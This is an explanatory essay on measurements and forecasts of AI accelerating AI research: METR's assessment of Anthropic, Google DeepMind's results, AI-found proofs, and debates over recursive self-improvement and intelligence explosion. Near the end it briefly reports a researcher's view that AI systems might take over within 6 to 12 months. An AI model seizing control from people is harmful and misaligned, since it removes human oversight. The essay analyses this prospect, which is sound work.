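People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, open-source developers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI. A later trial (METR, February 2026) suggested that AI had begun to help. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The true gain could be larger, because some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most had dropped out of the experiment. In a survey (METR, May 2026), participants typically said that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

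Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it is an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded from this increase that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). That is a large assumption, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

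In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The report relied partly on a small survey of how staff used the models. METR criticised Anthropic for drawing too much from the survey, objecting to its size and framing and noting that one missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research a good deal before it automated the whole job, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence that the model could not do the work.

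### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt by outsiders to measure the effect. For eleven weeks, METR's staff studied the company's training records, staffing data and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff did not use the unreleased models.

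The main calculation compared two rates of progress. Anthropic combines the results of many tests into a single index, and METR measured how fast the index rose from one model to the next, before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable choices give different answers:

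- Changing the assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed gives anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these versions fit the data about equally well.
- Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Based on this, the interviews and internal data, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks whose answers can be checked with a test. METR worried that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive.

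METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now ran many more of them.

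Karthik Tadepalli, writing on the forum LessWrong, thinks 80% is too high. Researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as for the final training run, and a company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

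where labour includes work by AI. If research compute stays the same, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles too, and much of the credit belongs to the compute. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50%.

Tadepalli's objection is good, though the answer depends partly on what we mean by "due to". If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run, AI still helped cause the purchase. His formula is also useful for checking what employees say. In informal Slack polls in October, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. By his formula, twelve times as much labour would make progress nearly four times as fast, even without more compute. METR's estimate was about two, so either the staff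 were too optimistic or their extra output was less useful for improving models.

Others cannot fully check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this drawback. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up too. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement.

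The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account had been incomplete. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

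### A different answer from Google

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI research from start to finish. The company consulted 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an index built from 92 tests of its Gemini models, according to the Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April, and people had to edit the rest.

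The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 1.3 times as fast, at the bottom of the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily be chance, but the test could also have missed a real speed-up. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google credited this to more investment and computing power.

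Six weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave the Financial Times a different explanation. He said that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in the company's models, including Argon (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The effect may have grown in the meantime, or become easier to see. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the October measurements, especially when his company is trying to catch up with its rivals.

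Google and Anthropic may also differ in how they use AI, so one company's result doesn't refute the other's. Both results show that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. AI wrote at least three-quarters of the code at Google, but the company could not detect a reliable change in its rate of progress.

### Who chooses the problem?

Both companies say people still decide what to work on. At Google DeepMind, people choose the research directions, plan the experiments and work out why training has gone wrong. Anthropic says people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. METR's interviewees described AI mainly as an assistant, though they saw early signs of more independent work. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model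 on its own.

It is unclear how large this gap is. Anthropic argues that great new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work. If Anthropic is right, a model could do most of the work of improving the next model without having a very original idea. Models might also acquire good judgement about problems, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked.

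The argument is much stronger for improvement than for theory. To explain how networks generalise, someone would have to decide which of their many odd features matter and what would count as a satisfying answer. These measurements don't show how well a model would do that. Anthropic's index counts tasks, so a theory that saved a thousand experiments might count as only one.

### Three results in mathematics

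Mathematics is better evidence about whether models can find deep theory. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He guided the approach for much of the way, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A 76,000-line version followed five days later.

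Attempts to prove the hypothesis had failed for 167 years, so a routine combination of known methods seems very unlikely to have been enough. A model can therefore contribute to new and difficult mathematics. But the hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and its proof contains nothing about how to build a learner. The proof is also 17 million lines long, so nobody can read it to find out why the hypothesis is true. A proof that a certain kind of network generalises could also fail to explain why it does, at least to human readers.

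The second result is closer to machine learning. A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of a linear function of some variables, subject to linear limits on them. For example, a bakery with limited flour and oven time might choose how many loaves and cakes to make to maximise profit. In symbols, the problem is to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, where x is the list of unknown amounts. Leonid Khachiyan found an efficient method in 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps it takes grows with the number of digits in A, b and c. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and limits, and grows no faster than a fixed power of that size.

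Nobody knew whether a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming existed until OpenAI released one, found by AI, on 24 November 2026. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, described this question as one of the two big open problems in her field. The other was whether a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. On the same day, OpenAI released the AI's proof that such a path does not always exist.

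Training a very simple learner is a linear program. Take a network with a single layer that has to sort examples into two classes, which we can label +1 and −1. If xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label, we need weights w such that

yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

These are linear constraints on w, so the new algorithm can find suitable weights whenever they exist. Rosenblatt's perceptron faced essentially the same problem in the 1950s. But Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in the late 1980s that adding two hidden units of a similar kind makes the problem NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for every case. Today's networks have millions of hidden units, and engineers train them by gradient descent. The new algorithm is therefore relevant to how people might have built learners seventy years ago, but has almost no bearing on current practice.

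The third result concerns minimum spanning trees. Given a set of towns and the cost of every possible road between them, the task is to connect them all as cheaply as possible. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that always does this in time proportional to the number of possible roads, without using random choices. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to check, simplify and clarify them. The result has a small use in machine learning, because some programs that sort unlabelled data into clusters begin by building a minimum spanning tree, but it does not help to explain neural networks.

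Its history, though, is a good example of a recipe without a full explanation. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for the same problem and proved that no method based on comparing costs could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast it was. Since a linear-time method exists, their algorithm must also take linear time. An AI found the theory that explains a fact about a design people already had, which is the kind of discovery the self-understanding claim requires. However, it was answering a very precise question that Pettie and Ramachandran had left open.

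### Theorems about learning

AI has also found results about learning itself. One of the clearest is in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* by Mark Sellke and Steven Yin (2025), which examines whether more data always helps. Some learners get worse with more data. For example, a model with 100 weights that fits straight-line relationships to noisy data can make much larger errors after 100 examples than after 50, because 100 weights are just enough to fit all the noise in 100 examples. Researchers have seen similar effects in neural networks.

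Sellke and Yin's paper covers a standard method called maximum likelihood, which chooses whatever setting would have made the data most probable. Suppose that a learner sees n numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and has to estimate its variance, a measure of how spread out the curve is. Maximum likelihood takes the average of the squared numbers. If r is the true variance divided by the estimate, the learner's error in predicting new numbers is

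½(r − 1 − ln r)

The error is zero when the estimate is exactly right. It averages about 0.82 with three numbers, 0.36 with four and 0.07 with ten. The paper proves that the average error always falls as n grows, for bell curves in any number of dimensions and for some other distributions. Other researchers had named the bell-curve case an open problem.

All the results came from versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Sellke and Yin asked the model to keep developing results, then checked and wrote up its proofs, but they did not suggest how to prove anything. The direction of the work therefore came partly from the model, although other people had posed the question it started from.

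There has been similar progress on gradient descent. In 1983, Yurii Nesterov published a faster version that builds up momentum, like a ball rolling downhill. After k steps on a convex (bowl-shaped) problem, the remaining error is at most some constant divided by k². But a bowl can have a flat bottom with many equally good points, and nobody had proved that Nesterov's method would settle on one of them instead of drifting forever. Uijeong Jang and Ernest Ryu proved that it does in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (2025), and ChatGPT helped them a great deal in finding the proof.

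In a smaller case from 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro a paper on gradient descent by Guy Barzilai, Ohad Shamir and Moslem Zamani. They had studied whether the error falls along a smooth curve that only flattens out, or can level off and then suddenly drop again. For convex problems whose slope changes at a rate of at most L, they proved that step sizes up to 1/L guarantee a curve that only flattens out, and that those above 1.75/L may not. GPT-5 Pro found a correct new proof that extended the guarantee to 1.5/L. By then the researchers had written a new version that extended it to 1.75/L, a stronger result than the model's.

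Language models have also worked on scaling laws, the formulas that predict a large network's error from the results of smaller ones. A typical law is

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants to fit. In *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (2025), Haowei Lin and colleagues gave an AI agent the results of more than 5,000 past experiments and let it propose new formulas. Its formulas predicted the results of larger experiments more accurately than the ones that human researchers had published. This is useful for designing models, and comes closer to practice than the theorems do, but it is still well short of an explanation.

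None of these results explains why a large neural network generalises. The theorems cover bell curves and bowl-shaped problems, while the error of a real network is a far more complicated function of its weights. The results all date from 2025, when models were much weaker than the ones that proved the Riemann hypothesis, so they are a poor guide to what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

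### How far the two claims get

The claim that models can help improve models has a good deal of support. Models have sped up training code more than skilled people could in several hours, and agents have beaten two researchers on a problem about how to train a model. These abilities probably speed up the development of better models at Anthropic, though nobody outside the company can be confident how much. There is no known case of a model designing its whole successor. People still choose the direction of the research, and that choice may be much of the difficulty.

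The self-understanding claim has less direct support, but the mathematics that language models did in 2026 makes it very hard to believe that they only recombine what people already know and could never find a deep theory of anything. That belief had been one of the main reasons to doubt the claim. A stronger doubt, which Klainerman shares, is whether models can find the right concepts and questions when nobody has supplied them, as is the case with generalisation.

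A model could answer that doubt without proving a theorem, but it would need to develop its own theory that repeatedly and correctly predicts how well unfamiliar designs generalise in cases where existing methods fail.

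## Does one improvement lead to a chain of them?

By late 2026, language models were helping to build better ones, and progress at Anthropic had apparently become about twice as fast. But this does not guarantee a chain of improvements. A better designer can find improvements that its maker could not, but the easiest ones have already been found. Progress keeps up its pace only if the designer's greater ability at least makes up for the greater difficulty of finding the improvements that remain.

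### Chalmers's induction

The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument step by step in a 2010 paper. He writes AI+ for a machine more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Call the first AI+ machine AI₁, and let δ be the amount by which it surpasses its makers. The argument then goes:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
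2. Whenever some AIₙ exists, it will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, unless something prevents this, such as a war or a decision not to build it.
3. If the series continues in this way for every n, it eventually reaches AI++.
4. Therefore, if there is AI+, there will be AI++ unless something prevents it.

The minimum step δ is essential. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its makers, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the original makers.

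The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2. Chalmers supports it with his "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that the difference between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

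Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections to this example. First, the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high after many rounds of improvement. Second, it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could avoid this second objection by talking about design ability throughout, but Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. Both objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis without much support, though they don't show that it is false.

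### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad accepts that AI might improve AI for a while, but doubts that growth would stay fast long enough to produce machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Forecasts based on curves of this shape have been wrong before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to the world's population and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026.

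Thorstad's first objection is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The other four are reasons to expect growth to slow down:

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one, even after adjusting for inflation.
- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast.
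- Physical limits get in the way. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they cannot keep shrinking.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the things engineers improve. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

The last objection depends on the choice of scale. An extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Nobody knows which kind of scale is right for intelligence. But we can study chains of improvement without measuring intelligence, by asking how much a better design adds to the research that produces the next one.

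Physical limits must eventually stop growth, but it could go a very long way first. The point about ideas is harder to answer, but chips kept improving at the usual rate between 1971 and 2014 even though semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, because companies put far more people and money into it. Falling productivity slows progress only when research effort grows too slowly to make up for it. The number of AI researchers might keep growing fast enough after the number of human researchers no longer can.

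### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thinks intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture as well as a brain, so improving only the brain would be like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

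Chollet appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance on average across all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence is always specialised. Yudkowsky replies that we do not face a random selection of all possible problems, because the real world contains patterns. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, a rule due to Laplace gives the next toss a probability of heads of

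(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule predicts heads with a probability of about 67%. It can learn any bias and loses very little if the coin is fair, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 73%, although neither would help in a world without patterns.

Chollet also argues that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience, but says this does not show that a learner needs a lot of it. In three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, overtook everything people had learned about Go.

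Chollet also argues that if intelligence brought proportionate power, people with exceptionally high IQs would be solving problems that defeat everyone else, and mostly they are not. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all very similar, so we can learn little from the differences between them about a mind with a very different design. Even the cleverest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket, but that does not show that no human can.

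Chollet thinks no single AI will build a better AI, because no single person could build one either and it takes a whole civilisation. But Yudkowsky points out that groups of people combine their thinking inefficiently. Garry Kasparov, for example, once won a chess game against thousands of players who worked out their moves together online.

Finally, Chollet says that science, manufacturing and investment already feed back into themselves, and that bottlenecks keep their progress roughly linear. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially because people often find ways around bottlenecks.

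Yudkowsky's arguments are stronger in most of these exchanges, because Chollet claimed that an explosion was impossible and his examples show only that it might be difficult. But AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games quickly, whereas a learner that designs its successor may need a long training run to test each design. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science has recently made only steady progress, though he blames bureaucracy.

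He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast. That would still be extraordinary, but his estimate allows for strongly diminishing returns.

### When growth speeds up

A standard economic model of research, developed by Charles Jones, makes the dispute more precise:

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the quality of the design. For language models, researchers often measure it by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. Halving the computing power doubles A.
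- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, whether human or AI.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. It is usually less than 1, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. Yudkowsky's guess corresponds to a λ of about 0.57, since 1,000^0.57 is about 50.
- β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate unless effort increases.

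While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does it, a better design lets the same computers do more research. Suppose that L then grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is now proportional to

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

So growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, and slows down if it is smaller. With λ = 0.6:

- If β = 0.5, doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07.
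- If β = 0.8, doubling A multiplies it by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87.

These small differences add up. If the first doubling of A takes a year, the next improvements take this long:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thousandfold improvement | 7.5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Second thousandfold improvement | 3.7 years | 10 years | 81 years |

In the first column, A would become infinite after about 15 years, so the formula must stop applying before then. In the last column, growth slows steadily but never stops. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is roughly the claim that λ is at least as large as β. Mahoney's logarithmic bound cannot settle this, because it limits a program's complexity, whereas A measures efficiency.

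Fast progress does not prove that λ exceeds β. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and shows that making research more productive at every stage can speed up progress without moving a system across that threshold. A system can also cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration. So the doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't show which side of the threshold the company is on.

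### Estimating the threshold

We don't need to know λ and β separately, because only their ratio matters. When A grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must be exactly making up for the growing difficulty. This means that

λ/β = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of L)

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that A and L have both been tripling every year. That makes the ratio 1, which is the threshold.

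But a better design may not increase research effort in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with two links that researchers could measure. Growth then speeds up by itself if

(λ/β) × (gain in effort from capability) × (gain in capability from A) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Multiplying A by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score. If λ/β is 1, each point must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

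The real gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic's staff later said that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, and people probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

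This calculation has some weaknesses. It gives an average for the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising. It also depends heavily on how fast A grows, about which researchers disagree:

| Yearly improvement in A | λ/β | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The last row uses an estimate by Anson Ho that covers all stages of training. If he is right, 9% per point is already enough. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4% per point, which is too low for every row. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated a twelvefold productivity gain. That would reach the 15% threshold only if their best model scored at most about 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet, and it probably scored more.

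Two of the economists, introducing the work in METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), call these estimates a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution is justified because plausible inputs give results on both sides of the threshold.

### Limits from computing power and experiments

By one estimate, only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest went into experiments.

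Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling AI labour while computing power stays fixed multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, this reduces the effective λ to 0.33. Doubling A then multiplies the growth rate by 0.89 instead of 1.07, so fixed computing power makes the chain of improvements slow down instead of speeding up.

The shortage would matter more if research needed labour and computing power in fixed proportions, because extra labour would then be useless once all the computers were busy. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour and computing power can replace each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

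A chain of improvements that slows down can still produce a lot of progress. Suppose a company automates its research labour and suddenly has a thousand times as much of it, while its computing power stays the same. In Tadepalli's formula, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, A starts growing about ten times as fast and then gradually slows. By the time growth is back to its old rate, A has improved about 130-fold. If A had been tripling every year, this is more than four years' worth of progress in less than two years.

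Better designs may also need more computing power to be of any use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that recent improvements in training methods helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 raises C from 50 to 100, but improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers. A company that could not get any more would have a reason to look for different methods.

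AI may also improve some parts of the work much more than others. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham (2026) expects agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, since testing ideas there takes little compute. He expects them to find the main stage of training harder, because testing a change on a large model takes a lot of compute. As with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, the parts that AI did not improve would limit the total gain, so progress would come in a spurt and then stall until someone improved them too.

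Companies can use the money they earn from better AI to buy more computers, which adds another feedback loop. But this loop is slow because it involves building power plants and data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

### What forecasters concluded in late 2026

Forecasts made before the autumn varied widely. In August 2025, experts typically gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, a measure that combines better methods with more computers, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In February 2026, a simple model by Kwa in METR's *Notes* predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by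 the end of 2028. His forecast only requires a system to be able to build one successor, which need not lead to a chain of them. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable".

METR's October study of Anthropic persuaded many people that events were moving faster. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the study found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

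The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had changed its mind several times over the previous year:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.
- In April, Kokotajlo (2026), who runs the group's blog, moved his central estimate for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason for Kokotajlo's change was simply that a new Claude model had impressed him.
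- In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the forecasts only slightly earlier.
- On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with a subtitle announcing that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the November forecasts. All the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher, able to take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's central estimate for the superhuman researcher was previously about 2030.

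The authors say METR's study influenced them more than anything else, so their forecast depends largely on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. If Tadepalli is right that it caused less than half, the case for 2027 is considerably weaker. The forecast also assumes that AI will soon acquire good research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

The second forecast needs a further premise. A superhuman researcher would let research effort grow as the design improved, but λ might still not exceed β. For such a researcher to lead to the automation of all white-collar work within months, either growth must keep speeding up or the first burst of progress must be very large.

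Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He accepts the trend but thinks the data are noisy, and points out that a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot. Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress very soon, thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

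Many of the early dates assume that benchmark results show how well AI can do real research. Naam rejects this premise in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites OpenAI data showing that the length of the tasks its models complete 80% of the time in actual work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasters' curves predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, so he has not shown that METR is wrong about that company. But METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks with clear tests, and Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a general one. If AI gets much better at those tasks without getting much better at choosing what to work on, research effort will grow more slowly than A, and the dates in 2027 will probably be too early.
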